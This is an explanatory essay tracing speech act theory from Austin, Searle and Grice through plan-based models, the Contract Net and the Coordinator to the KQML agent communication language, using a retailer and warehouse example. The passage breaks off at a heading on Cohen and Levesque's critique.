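# Speech act theory and agent communication languages: from KQML and FIPA ACL to language-model agents

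## Speech act theory and the problem of messages between programs

Speech act theory is the part of the philosophy of language that deals with what people do by speaking, such as stating, asking, ordering, promising and apologising. Philosophers developed it between the 1950s and the 1970s with human conversation in mind. In the 1990s, computer scientists borrowed it to give a fixed meaning to the messages that programs send one another.

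The programs discussed here are agents, which act for a user or owner and can decide for themselves whether to do what another program asks. A message is whatever one agent sends another in one transmission, usually some content along with the sender's identity and the message type. An agent communication language (ACL) is a standard format for these messages that defines what each type means. The two main ones are KQML, from the early 1990s, and FIPA ACL, which a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, issued later that decade.

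Many current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to generate more. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and its provider usually charges by the token.

### Telling a fact from an order

Suppose a retailer's agent sends a warehouse's agent the message "order 417 ships on Friday". This could be a statement of fact, a question missing its question mark, an instruction to ship on Friday, or a proposal. The receiving agent should respond differently to each (store the date, look it up and reply, book a lorry, accept or decline). Different companies wrote the two programs, so neither programmer can count on knowing what the other intended.

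When one part of a program calls a procedure, the procedure runs, barring an error, but an agent may refuse a request. The warehouse's agent works for the warehouse, so it can turn down a retailer's request for a Friday shipment if the lorries are full or the retailer has unpaid bills. The sender therefore needs a way to mark what kind of message it has sent, and both sides need to agree on what a message achieves when the receiver does not comply.

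### Austin: utterances as actions

Philosophers had met both questions in ordinary English. In *How to Do Things with Words*, the text of his 1955 Harvard lectures, Austin (1962) observes that grammar offers only a few poor ways, such as word order and mood, to tell statements from questions and commands. He mainly argued against the assumption that statements only describe things, truly or falsely. As counterexamples, he collected sentences that look like statements but are used to do something else. Someone who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing a bottle against the stem is naming the ship, not describing the naming. The same goes for "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" and for "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will. Austin called these utterances performatives. The literature on ACLs uses the word slightly differently, for the label on a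 message that names its speech act, such as *inform* or *request*.

Austin held that a performative is neither true nor false but can go wrong, and he listed six rules for performing one properly. Four of them concern the procedure. There must be an accepted convention for performing the act with words, the people and circumstances must suit it, and the participants must carry it out both correctly and completely. If any of these conditions fails, the act misfires, which means it does not take place. For example, announcing a bet after the race is over does not make a bet, and a ship's purser who conducts a wedding in place of the captain does not marry the couple. The other two rules require the speaker to have the thoughts or intentions that the procedure calls for, and to behave accordingly afterwards. Breaking either of these is an abuse, but the act still takes place, so a man who says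 "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word has still made a promise.

In one of Austin's examples of a misfire, a castaway on a desert island tells another to go and pick up wood, and the other replies, "I don't take orders from you". A captain could have given that order on a ship. Austin did not much mind whether we say that the speaker lacked authority or that an earlier step, such as a promise to obey, was missing. Two agents with different owners are normally in the castaways' position, since neither can command the other unless a prior arrangement has put it in charge. Other acts need the hearer's cooperation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes, a person who offers a bet that nobody accepts has tried to bet but failed. Austin added that someone must normally hear a promise and understand it as one, and that the law takes special precautions about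 this when serving writs. Messages on a network can also get lost, so an ACL needs some equivalent precaution.

Austin treated insincerity differently. A promise ought to be sincere, but a speaker who makes an insincere one is still bound by it. Austin held that "our word is our bond" and rejected the idea that a promise is the outward sign of an inward, spiritual act, because that idea would give the bigamist an excuse for his "I do" and the welsher a defence for his "I bet".

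By the middle of the lectures Austin had given up the contrast between performatives and statements. "I state that…" has the form of a performative and yet introduces something true or false, while a statement about the present King of France, who does not exist, seems void in much the way that a bequest of somebody else's watch is void. In place of the contrast he distinguished three acts that a speaker performs with nearly any utterance:

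- The locutionary act is the act of saying certain words with a certain sense and reference. He said to me, "You can't do that".
- The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them. He protested against my doing it.
- The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them. He stopped me, or perhaps only annoyed me.

Austin was mainly interested in the illocutionary act, and he distinguished the "force" of an utterance from its meaning. The sentence "It is going to charge", said of a bull, may be clear and still leave open whether the speaker is giving a warning. He offered a rough test to separate force from effect. People can say "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but they cannot say "I convince you that". Sadock's handbook survey, *Speech Acts*, notes an exception: threatening seems to be an illocutionary act, although nobody threatens by saying "I threaten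 you with a failing grade". Sadock also mentions another reading of the bull example, in which the speaker only asserts something and the hearer's alarm is a by-product.

For agents, the useful part of speech act theory is the distinction between illocutionary force and perlocutionary effect, even though some cases are hard to classify. The retailer's agent has made a request once the warehouse's agent has received the message and recognised it as a request. A lorry leaving on Friday would be a perlocutionary effect, and whether that happens is up to the receiver.

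### Searle: force, content and conditions

The American philosopher John Searle developed Austin's observations into something closer to a specification. *What is a Speech Act?* (Searle, 1965) compares five sentences that a speaker would normally use to perform different acts: "Will John leave the room?" (asking), "John will leave the room" (predicting), "John, leave the room!" (ordering), "Would that John left the room" (wishing) and "If John will leave the room, I will leave also" (stating a conditional intention). In all five, the speaker refers to John and predicates leaving the room of him. Searle called this common content the proposition, and he came to write the whole act as F(p), where F is the illocutionary force and p is the propositional content.

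English marks F with word order, stress, intonation, punctuation, the mood of the verb and verbs such as "I warn", but often leaves it to context. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. The wording can also suggest the wrong force. "Could you close the door?", an example in the encyclopedia's entry *Paul Grice*, is worded as a question but used as a request. Designers of a message format can easily avoid these problems by giving F its own field. The messages *inform*(order 417 ships on Friday) and *request*(order 417 ships on Friday) then have the same content, and the receiver can tell them apart without guessing.

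A label helps only if both programmers attach the same meaning to it. Searle's other contribution can help define that meaning. He asked what conditions must hold for someone to have made a promise, as one might work out the rules of chess by watching people play. He sorted these conditions into four kinds and suggested that the same kinds apply to other acts. The conditions for a request and a promise are given below, with S for the speaker, H for the hearer and A for the action.

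| Condition | Request | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional content | A future act A of H | A future act A of S |
| Preparatory | It is not obvious that H is doing A or about to do it anyway | H would prefer that S do A, and S believes this; it is not obvious to both that S will do A anyway |
| Sincerity | S wants H to do A | S intends to do A |
| Essential | The utterance is an attempt to get H to do A | The utterance counts as undertaking an obligation to do A |

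The retailer's request must be for something the warehouse could still do, so asking for the order to leave last Tuesday makes no sense. If the warehouse has already confirmed Friday, the request is pointless and to that extent defective. The retailer should want the goods to leave on Friday, and the message must be an attempt to bring that about. If the message were a command instead of a request, Searle would add the preparatory condition that the speaker has authority over the hearer.

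If the warehouse promises to ship on Friday, the promised action is its own. The retailer must want the shipment, since a pledge to do something the hearer does not want is closer to a threat. The essential condition matters most: the promise counts as taking on an obligation to ship. Searle compared this condition to the rule that a touchdown counts as six points. Nobody needs to explain how the ball produces the points, because the rule defines the game. A standard for messages can likewise specify that sending a *promise* message counts as taking on an obligation.

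The sincerity condition was harder for Searle to state, because he agreed with Austin that insincere promises are still promises. He therefore amended the condition for promises in general, replacing "S intends to do A" with the requirement that S take responsibility for intending to do A. This explains why "I promise to do A but I do not intend to do A" sounds absurd even from a liar. *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), a chapter of Searle's book on speech acts, likewise allows that a condition can be part of the concept of an act and still fail in a particular case without undoing the act. Designers of ACLs could therefore base the sincerity condition on the sender's mental state or on what the sender takes responsibility for. A program that receives a message can check the second far more easily, but researchers on planning, and later FIPA with its formal preconditions, built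 mainly on the speaker's beliefs and intentions.

Philosophers also disagreed about how a hearer recognises the force of an utterance. Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that to mean something is to intend an effect in the hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Searle replied with the example of an American soldier, captured by Italian troops, who recites the one line of German verse he knows in the hope that they will take him for a German officer. The soldier has the intention that Grice's analysis requires, but the line still means "Knowest thou the land where the lemon trees bloom?" Searle concluded that meaning depends on convention as well as intention. P. F. Strawson, as Sadock recounts, argued that weddings and ship launchings depend on convention, but everyday remarks succeed because the hearer recognises what the speaker intends. Programs written by strangers have little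 shared background for inferring intentions. A published standard gives them a convention to use instead, so Searle's position is the more practical one for them.

### How many kinds of message?

Anyone who designs an ACL has to choose a list of performatives, and ordinary verbs are a poor guide. Austin sorted illocutionary acts into five classes, but Searle objected in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) that these were really classes of English verbs. Austin put "describe" in two of them. "Announce" names a manner of speaking rather than a kind of act, since one can announce an order, a promise or a report.

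Searle based his classes chiefly on the point of the act, the psychological state it expresses, and its direction of fit. He explained direction of fit with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective writes down everything he takes, and when they leave the shop the two lists are identical. If the detective finds that he wrote "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can correct his list. But if the man bought pork chops when his wife's list said bacon, changing the list won't fix the mistake. The detective's words have to fit the world, while the husband has to make the world fit the words. The same distinction applies to an agent when a message's content and the facts disagree. A wrong *inform* calls for a correction to the data, and an unmet *request* calls for some action.

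| Class | Point of the act | Direction of fit | State expressed | Searle's notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives (state, conclude) | Commit S to the truth of p | Words to world | Belief | ⊢ ↓ B(p) |
| Directives (request, order) | Try to get H to do A | World to words | Want | ! ↑ W(H does A) |
| Commissives (promise, vow) | Commit S to doing A | World to words | Intention | C ↑ I(S does A) |
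| Expressives (thank, apologise) | Express a state of mind about something | None | Varies | E ∅ (P)(S/H + property) |
| Declarations (appoint, resign) | Make p the case by declaring it | Both | None | D ↕ ∅ (p) |

In 1975 Searle called the first class "representatives"; "assertives" is the later name. He counts questions as directives, because the person who asks is trying to get the hearer to perform a speech act, so a query is a kind of request. Declarations nearly always need an institution, such as a church, a court or a company, in which speaker and hearer hold the right positions. Two agents that meet on an open network have no such institution unless somebody has built one.

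Searle wanted to merge directives and commissives, since they share a direction of fit, but found he could not because a promise obliges the speaker, while a request doesn't necessarily oblige the hearer. Similarly, a software agent is free to refuse a request.

Searle's view of assertion changed. In 1965 he described it as an attempt to inform the hearer and convince him. In 1975 he held that its point is to commit the speaker to the truth of the proposition, and he denied that statements are by definition attempts to produce an effect in the hearer. I think the later account suits software agents better, because a receiver that does not believe a message can still hold the sender to it.

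### Grice: honesty and economy in conversation

Conditions on single acts do not settle which message to send, or how much to put in it. For that the usual source is Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, from lectures of 1967. Grice held that people who talk to each other normally share some purpose, and that each expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. He called this the cooperative principle and placed more specific maxims under four headings:

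- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Quality has a special place among Grice's maxims. He remarked that people judge a long-winded speaker less harshly than one who says what he believes to be false. He even considered leaving the first maxim of quality, which forbids such falsehoods, off the list, because the other maxims come into operation only if speakers satisfy it. A falsehood is of no use to the hearer even if it is relevant, brief and orderly, and a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. If the warehouse's agent reports that order 417 has left when it has not, the retailer's agent will pass the error on to a customer. The demand for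 evidence also matters, because an agent can believe a date from an unreliable source and repeat it without lying. Grice thought that people mostly keep to the maxims out of habit, and that telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies. Lying is no harder for simple programs, which can send "shipped" as easily as "not shipped".

Grice's maxims of quantity and relation bear on the cost of messages between agents. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, Grice wrote, I expect you to hand me four, "rather than two or six". He was less sure that giving too much breaches cooperation. It might be "merely a waste of time", though it can also raise side issues or lead the hearer to look for a point that is not there. He also suspected that the maxim of relation made a separate rule against surplus information unnecessary, since such information is usually irrelevant. Searle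 similarly used a principle of least effort in language to explain what is wrong with pointless requests and promises. For agents that run on language models, surplus information also costs money, because its tokens are usually billed once when the sender writes them and again when the receiver reads them.

Grice acknowledged that he had not shown why anyone should follow the maxims. For a time he was drawn to the idea of a tacit contract, like the one between two people who have started repairing a car together, but it fitted quarrels and letter-writing badly. He hoped instead to prove that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information has reason to cooperate, though he was not sure he could. He noted that people can share an immediate aim even when their further aims conflict, as when two people repair a car while each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded.

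## Speech acts as steps in a plan, 1979–1990

Searle's conditions let a reader judge whether somebody has made a request, but a program also has to work out when to make one. Cohen and Perrault's *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979) treated this as planning, which AI researchers already knew how to program.

A planning program starts from a description of the world and a goal, and searches for a series of actions that leads from one to the other. It represents each type of action as an operator, with preconditions that must hold before the action and effects that hold after it. For example, moving from the kitchen to the hall has the precondition that the robot is in the kitchen and the effect that it is in the hall. The program usually works backwards from the goal, picking an operator that achieves it, turning any unmet preconditions into new goals, and repeating until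 no unmet preconditions remain. Most planners also assume that an action changes only what its operator lists as effects, so the operator doesn't have to list everything that stays the same.

### Requests and informs as operators

Requesting and informing change what agents believe about each other, rather than physical facts such as a robot's location, so a planner for speech acts needs a notation for other agents' minds. Cohen and Perrault wrote S BELIEVE P and S WANT P, and allowed these to nest, so that S BELIEVE H BELIEVE P means that S believes that H believes P. Disagreeing with someone takes two levels of nesting. A successful lie takes three, because the liar believes P and believes that the victim believes that the liar believes P is false, and a victim who sees through the lie needs four.

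The table shows their two operators. S is the speaker, H is the hearer, A is an action by H, and P is a proposition. H CANDO A means that the practical preconditions of A hold for H.

| | REQUEST(S, H, A) | INFORM(S, H, P) |
|---|---|---|
| Can-do precondition, first version | S BELIEVE H CANDO A, and S BELIEVE H BELIEVE H CANDO A | S BELIEVE P |
| Can-do precondition, final version | H CANDO A | P |
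| Want precondition | S BELIEVE S WANT to make this request | S BELIEVE S WANT to give this information |
| Effect | H BELIEVE S BELIEVE S WANT A | H BELIEVE S BELIEVE P |

Both effects fall short of the speaker's goal. After a successful request, the hearer believes that the speaker wants A but may still refuse. Cohen and Perrault therefore added an operator called CAUSE-TO-WANT. Its preconditions are that H believes S wants A and that H believes H can do A, and its effect is that H wants to do A. A similar operator, CONVINCE, takes H from believing that S believes P to believing P. They admitted that these definitions were too simple, since people need more than knowledge of someone's wishes before they act on them.

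Their worked example gets a man called John out of a room. The same steps serve a program that has no hands and wants a door open, with John standing beside it:

1. The goal is an open door, and the operator OPEN(John, door) has that effect.
2. John must be able to open the door, and he is. He must also want to open it, and as far as the program knows he does not, so his wanting to becomes the new goal.
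3. CAUSE-TO-WANT has that effect. John already believes that he can open the door, but he does not yet believe that the program wants him to.
4. REQUEST(program, John, OPEN) produces this belief. Its can-do precondition holds, and its want precondition holds because the request is already part of the program's plan.

The program has nothing left to plan, so it sends the request.

If John had already wanted to open the door, planning would have stopped at step 2 and the program would have made no request. The general rule against planning for what is already the case thus replaces the condition Searle needed to rule out pointless requests. His sincerity condition for requests also needs no separate statement, because the program plans a request only when its goal is for John to open the door. For informing, however, Cohen and Perrault had to add the speaker's belief in P as a precondition,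 and they came to doubt that Searle's "sincerity" referred to the same feature in every act.

They then tested whether the operators could combine. Like Searle, they treated questions as requests. But a program that planned a question using INFORM would have to know the answer first. They therefore added one operator for telling someone the value of a description, such as where Mary is, and another for telling someone whether a proposition is true. To plan a question with these operators, the program only has to believe that the hearer knows the answer.

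Requests through a third party, such as "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is", caused more problems. Under the first version of REQUEST, the program could not send John to Tom unless it already believed that John thought Tom knew where the key was. People make such requests without such a belief, so the final version leaves the speaker's beliefs out of the can-do preconditions. John can also infer from the request that the program thinks Tom knows, since it would be unlikely to send him to Tom otherwise.

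Although the change to INFORM appears to drop sincerity, a program that speaks for itself and follows the definition will never plan to inform anyone of something it believes false, because a planner checks preconditions against its own beliefs. This does not protect the hearer from a sender built differently, since CONVINCE requires only that the hearer think the sender believes P. Cohen and Perrault noticed that a liar could also come to believe P. Once the hearer reports being convinced, the liar could take the hearer's belief as a reason to believe P too. They left this "bizarre behavior" to later research, and had limited their work to conversations between people who cooperate on a task. They also left out promises, because belief and want alone cannot account for obligation.

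### Working back from the message to the plan

John also has to work out what a message is for, which is difficult when its wording suggests a different act. In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), Perrault and Allen proposed that hearers do this by working backward from the utterance to the speaker's plan. When a customer asks "Where are the steaks?" and the shop assistant replies "How many do you want?", the assistant has guessed the customer's plan and started helping with it.

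Each planning rule has a counterpart for guessing plans. If someone wants to perform an action, they probably want its effects. If they want a precondition of some action to hold, they may want that action too. And if they want to know whether something is true, they may want it to be true, or else false. At dinner, "Do you have the salt?" is on the surface a request to say whether the hearer has the salt. The hearer can reason as follows:

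1. The speaker wants me to say whether I have the salt, so she wants to know whether I have it.
2. She may want to know because she wants me to have it.
3. Having the salt is a precondition of passing it, so she wants me to pass it.
4. She meant me to work this out, so she has asked me to pass the salt.

These inferences are guesses, and the hearer could have stopped at step 1 and said "yes". Perrault and Allen used rules of thumb to choose between readings. One rule gives a lower rating to any plan whose result already holds. If the salt is plainly in front of the hearer, the speaker already knows that the hearer has it, so a plan to find out makes no sense.

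The fourth step separates a request from a hint that a kind person happens to act on. A hearer who is asked "Do you know the secret?" might take it as a yes/no question, guess that the speaker would like to hear the secret, and tell her just to be helpful. If he decides instead that she intended him to reach that conclusion, she has requested the secret. Perrault and Allen generally preferred the reading that attributes more intention to the speaker, except where several incompatible conclusions were possible, since a speaker could not count on the hearer to pick the right one.

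The linguists David Gordon and George Lakoff had already proposed rules that turn certain literal questions and statements directly into requests. Perrault and Allen objected that these rules did not cover "Is the salt near you?" and did not explain why "Do I want the salt?" fails as a request. In their own account, the first question works as a request because the hearer must be near the salt to reach it and so to pass it, and the second fails because a speaker learns nothing by asking others what she wants.

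Allen wrote a program that used the method to act as an information clerk at a railway station. It accepted simple English sentences and could handle all the examples in the paper, although a railway clerk's customers have only a few likely goals. In other settings, the rules classify too many sentences as requests. "Are you able to reach the salt?" has the same literal meaning as "Can you reach the salt?", and both count as requests under the rules, but normally only the second is one. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the program has to search through many partial plans to interpret one sentence. Perrault and Allen expected an efficient system to skip many of the steps.

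Munindar Singh later argued, in the chapter *Communications* of his book on multiagent systems, that agents whose messages carry a speech-act label need none of this unless they talk to people. I find his argument convincing for indirect requests. But the label does not show why the sender made the request, and a receiver that wants to help with the rest of the plan still has to infer the reason.

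### Intention as choice with commitment

The 1979 theory had no satisfactory logic for WANT, and it allowed an agent to want to open a door at one moment and forget about it the next. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque aimed to specify when an agent may give up a goal. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions have a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot fill.

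Their logic uses BEL for what an agent believes and GOAL for what it has chosen to pursue. A persistent goal is a choice that the agent sticks to:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, ALWAYS ¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)]

Agent x has a persistent goal p if it wants p to become true, believes that p is not yet true, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that it never will be. Suppose the warehouse's agent has a persistent goal that order 417 ships. It may stop trying once it believes that the order has left or that the goods are gone for good. It may not stop merely because it prefers another job. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), describe such an agent as "fanatically committed". A warehouse would want a less rigid agent that also stops if the retailer cancels. Cohen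 and Levesque allowed for this with a version that ties the goal to a further condition, such as the retailer still wanting the order.

An intention is a persistent goal about one's own action:

INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The part inside DONE describes doing *a* while believing that one is about to do it. This rules out accidents, so if a fault makes the warehouse's agent send the shipping order unawares, the agent has not carried out its intention. The theory also avoids treating every expected side effect as intended. The agent may expect that shipping order 417 on Friday will delay order 418, but it need not intend the delay. If a second lorry turns up and prevents the delay, the agent has no reason to look for another way to cause it.

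Speech acts can then follow from the general theory of action. In the earlier *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, Cohen and Levesque (1988) derived Searle's conditions on requesting from principles of rational action and an account of imperative sentences. They concluded that a theory need not take illocutionary acts as basic, and that the hearer need not explicitly recognise which act the speaker has performed. Searle, by contrast, held that the rules of an act define it. Later designers still gave every message an explicit label.

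Under Cohen and Levesque's concept of an attempt, a request can succeed even if the hearer does nothing about it. An attempt has a goal, which the agent hopes to achieve, and a minimum result, which it intends to achieve. If I ask you to close the door, my goal is that you close it, and the minimum result is that you understand that I want you to. I have still made the request if you heard me and refused, but if you did not hear me, I should ask again. Ira Smith and Cohen used the concept in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996).

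A speaker can normally secure the minimum because anyone who receives the message and knows the language can see what the speaker is asking for. Whether the hearer closes the door depends on the hearer's other goals, which the speaker does not control, and Smith and Cohen let the hearer refuse for any reason. Even the minimum takes some trust, since a speaker can say "close the door" without wanting it closed. Because the hearer otherwise knows only what the speaker has said, Smith and Cohen assumed that no agent ever wants another to believe something false. Assuming a reliable network as well, they could prove that a speaker who asserts something believes it.

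### Bids and promises

Other researchers structured messages without having programs model each other's beliefs and goals. Reid Smith published the Contract Net in 1980 for networks of processors that work on parts of one large problem, such as interpreting signals from scattered sensors. A processor with a task to assign acts as the task's manager and announces it. Other processors reply with bids, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it judges most suitable. The winner reports its results to the manager and can also divide the task and announce the parts in the same way.

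Smith tried to limit message traffic. If every announcement goes to every processor and every processor bids, arranging the work can soon use up the network's capacity. He therefore had each announcement specify which processors were eligible, so that the others would not reply. The announcement also set a deadline for bids, and it kept both messages short by describing the task only briefly and specifying what a bid should contain. A manager that already had information identifying a suitable processor could contact it directly.

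A processor in the Contract Net can respond to an announcement without inferring what the manager believes, so interpreting a message takes far less work than it does for Allen's railway clerk. However, Smith's messages are mainly useful for sharing out tasks. He also assumed that the processors shared a goal, so the scheme has no defence against a bidder that exaggerates its abilities to win a contract. The Contract Net relies on honest bids because of the setting Smith designed it for, whereas Smith and Cohen stated their assumption of sincerity explicitly.

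Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, took up the part of speech act theory that Cohen and Perrault had put aside. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), they described office work as a network of conversations in which people make and fulfil commitments. In their basic "conversation for action", one person makes a request, and the other can promise to fulfil it, decline, or make a counteroffer. After a promise, the second person reports that the work is done, and the first either declares it satisfactory or sends it back. Either can also withdraw along the way. Their diagram of the conversation shows who has to act next and which replies are possible, and readers can follow it without knowing what either person privately believes. Later researchers on software agents also defined messages by the commitments they create.

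Smith and Cohen showed that much of Winograd and Flores's conversation for action follows from their own definitions of requesting, confirming and refusing. A request and a confirmation give the two agents a joint goal, and an agent that finds the goal achieved or impossible must try to let the other know. But Smith and Cohen's proof starts from agents' beliefs and goals, which an outsider cannot inspect, while Winograd and Flores started from moves that both people can see.

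Flores's company, Action Technologies, sold an email program called the Coordinator that used this model. When writing a message, users chose what kind of conversation they were starting, such as a request or an offer, and could set dates for a reply and for completion. The recipient then saw a menu of suitable replies. The program tracked which promises were still open, so users could see what they had promised others and what others had promised them.

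Some users found this oppressive. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1994), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that software which makes people sort their intentions into fixed categories carries an agenda of discipline and control. A vague "I'll see what I can do" may be the most honest answer an employee can give, but a menu limited to a promise, a refusal or a counteroffer excludes it. Winograd replied that people in large organisations often need explicit agreements because they cannot rely on knowing each other well. Both points seem right to me, and which matters more depends on who is talking. Two programs from different companies have no working relationship to damage, and their owners may well want a record of what each has promised.

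## KQML, the first shared language for agents, 1990–1997

The Coordinator handled messages between people. The first shared language for programs, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which the US defence research agency DARPA launched around 1990. AI researchers had by then built many expert systems and other programs that reason from stored facts and rules. Each program kept its knowledge in its own format, so other programs could rarely use it. Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, recount that dozens of researchers from universities and companies joined the effort, which was most active for about five years. They split the problem of a common language into three parts:

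- KQML marks what the sender is doing with a piece of knowledge, such as asserting it or asking about it.
- The Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF) expresses the knowledge itself, in a version of first-order logic.
- An ontology defines the terms, so that "ship" means the same thing to both programs. The effort also produced Ontolingua, a language with supporting tools for writing ontologies.

In Searle's notation F(p), KQML supplies the force F and KIF the proposition p, while the ontology defines the words in p. The designers kept the parts independent, so agents could also use KQML with content in Prolog or SQL. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) explains that the designers intended KIF mainly as an "interlingua", a common format for translating between other formats. Translating directly between ten formats takes 90 one-way translators,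 but translating through an interlingua takes only 20.

One of the first test cases was military transport planning. *An Overview of KQML* (Finin, McKay and Fritzson, 1992) describes a demonstration in which a planning program completed a plan before a simulator checked whether the transport would work. If a scheduler could instead report a conflict as soon as it found one, the planner could switch to another plan before other programs wasted work on the first. Finin and his colleagues expected such a system to have about a hundred components, some of which would join or leave while the rest were running. Nobody could set up the connections in advance, so the components needed a general way to send each other requests.

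The original papers on KQML include the 1992 overview and *KQML as an agent communication language* (1994), by Finin, Fritzson, Donald McKay and Robin McEntire. Some recent surveys mistakenly credit the language to Michael Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel. Genesereth belonged to the working group that designed KQML, and he also worked on KIF. The confusion may have started with a 1994 article in which he and Ketchpel equated being an agent with being able to exchange knowledge in an ACL.

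### The parts of a message

The retailer's agent could use this KQML message to ask the warehouse's agent when order 417 ships:

```
(ask-one
   :sender      retailer
   :receiver    warehouse
   :reply-with  q417
   :language    KIF
   :ontology    shipping
   :content     (ship-day order417 ?day))
```

The first word is the performative. The parameters follow in any order, each with a keyword and a value. The term *?day* is a blank for the receiver to fill in. The answer will include the label q417 in its *:in-reply-to* parameter, so the retailer's agent can match the answer to the question even if the agent has sent several questions at once.

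KQML's designers thought of a message as having three layers. The content layer is the value of *:content*. The communication layer holds the sender, the receiver and the reply label. The message layer holds the performative and the names of the content language and the ontology. In the 1992 design, each layer was a wrapper around the one inside it. A year later, *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) put everything in a single list and used nesting only to place one message inside another. KQML software reads the content only to find where it ends, so a program can route a message whose content it can't interpret.

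KQML's notation comes from Lisp, the programming language of the first implementations. The working group chose it because people can read it and programs can parse it easily. XML only became a standard in 1998, so surveys that describe KQML's original encoding as XML are wrong. Labrou and Finin later proposed an XML encoding, partly so that programmers could use existing parsers instead of writing their own.

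### The virtual knowledge base

The designers had to define the performatives without knowing how any particular agent worked inside, so they treated every agent as if it managed a store of beliefs and goals, which they called its virtual knowledge base. The agent might really be an ordinary database or a circuit-design program, with some extra code to translate. Finin and colleagues used the virtual knowledge base to define about forty performatives in the 1993 draft. The table shows the main ones, with S for the sender and R for the receiver.

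| Performative | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ask-if | S wants to know whether a sentence is in R's knowledge base | Does order 417 ship on Friday? |
| ask-one | S wants one of R's answers to a question | When does order 417 ship? |
| tell | The sentence is in S's knowledge base | Order 417 ships on Friday |
| achieve | S wants R to make something true | Get order 417 shipped on Friday |
| subscribe | S wants updates to R's response to a message | Let me know if the date changes |
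| advertise | S is well suited to handling a type of message | I can answer questions about shipping dates |

All of these definitions concern the sender. Agents may have conflicting aims, so the draft leaves the receiver free to choose its response. A *tell* therefore reports only what the sender's knowledge base contains, and the receiver need not believe it. An *untell* reports that a sentence is not in the sender's knowledge base. If the warehouse's agent has no date for order 417, it can *untell* that the order ships on Friday, but it cannot *tell* that the order does not ship on Friday.

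An agent could support any subset of KQML's performatives and add new ones, provided it used the reserved names as defined. Two agents could therefore both comply with KQML and have no performatives in common.

### Asking through a facilitator

The retailer's agent may not know which agent to ask. KQML addressed this with facilitators, agents that help others find each other. Shapiro and Chalupsky's *KQML* (1992) compares facilitators to secretaries. In its example, a boss wants to question somebody who knows recursive function theory, a branch of mathematical logic. Two secretaries can arrange this without understanding the subject themselves. The boss's secretary calls other secretaries until one has a boss who knows the subject, and that second secretary then translates the questions into German.

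With a facilitator, the question about order 417 could go as follows:

1. The warehouse's agent sends the facilitator an *advertise* message. Its content is an *ask-one* that names KIF and the shipping ontology but leaves out the question. Missing parameters can take any legal value, so this is an offer to answer any such question about shipping.
2. The retailer's agent sends the facilitator a *recommend-one* message that contains its question.
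3. The facilitator compares the question with the advertisements it has received, and replies with the name of the warehouse's agent.
4. The retailer's agent sends its *ask-one* directly to the warehouse's agent.
5. The warehouse's agent replies with a *tell* whose content is (ship-day order417 friday).

In step 2, the retailer's agent could instead have sent *broker-one*, and the facilitator would have asked the warehouse's agent the question and passed back the answer. With *recruit-one*, the facilitator passes on the question, but the answer goes straight to the retailer's agent. Not counting the advertisement, recommending and brokering each take four messages and recruiting takes three. But after a recommendation, *Facilitators and Mediators*, an account of these exchanges, notes that the retailer's agent "is then free to initiate a dialog" with the agent it has found. Each further question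 therefore takes only two messages.

The facilitator's job in step 3 can require knowledge of the subject. Finin and colleagues gave the example of an agent with a question about cows and a knowledge base that advertises answers about mammals. Comparing the two words will not produce a match, so the facilitator needs to know that cows are mammals. Finin and colleagues also expected problems as networks grew. Every machine could keep its own list of services on a small network, but with more than ten or twenty machines the announcements would become a noticeable burden. A single central list would become a bottleneck on a very large network.

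### Honesty as an optional policy

KQML did not require agents to be honest. In an appendix to the 1993 draft, Finin and colleagues listed honesty among several policies that system designers might adopt. Under this policy, the meaning KQML gives a message is true of its sender. Under "gullibility", agents adopt other agents' beliefs when these are consistent with their own. Under "pertinence", which is similar to Grice's maxim of relation, agents send only messages that they believe might benefit others.

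This arrangement suits a system with one designer, who can choose the policies for every agent. Competing firms might want their agents to be honest but not gullible, but none of KQML's reserved parameters lets an agent state which policies it follows. If the retailer's agent does not know whether the warehouse's agent follows the honesty policy, it cannot rely on a *tell* to learn even what the warehouse's agent believes.

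The designers also considered efficiency, mainly in finding answers. A logical search could run for a very long time, while a few dozen extra characters in a message added very little overhead. In the 1992 design, the sender could give a question a "work level" to tell the receiver how much reasoning to spend on it. The sender could ask for a quick and probably incomplete answer, an unlimited search, or a maximum number of work units. The 1993 draft no longer had this setting, but an agent could request answers one at a time and send *discard* when it had enough.

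### Cohen and Levesque's critique

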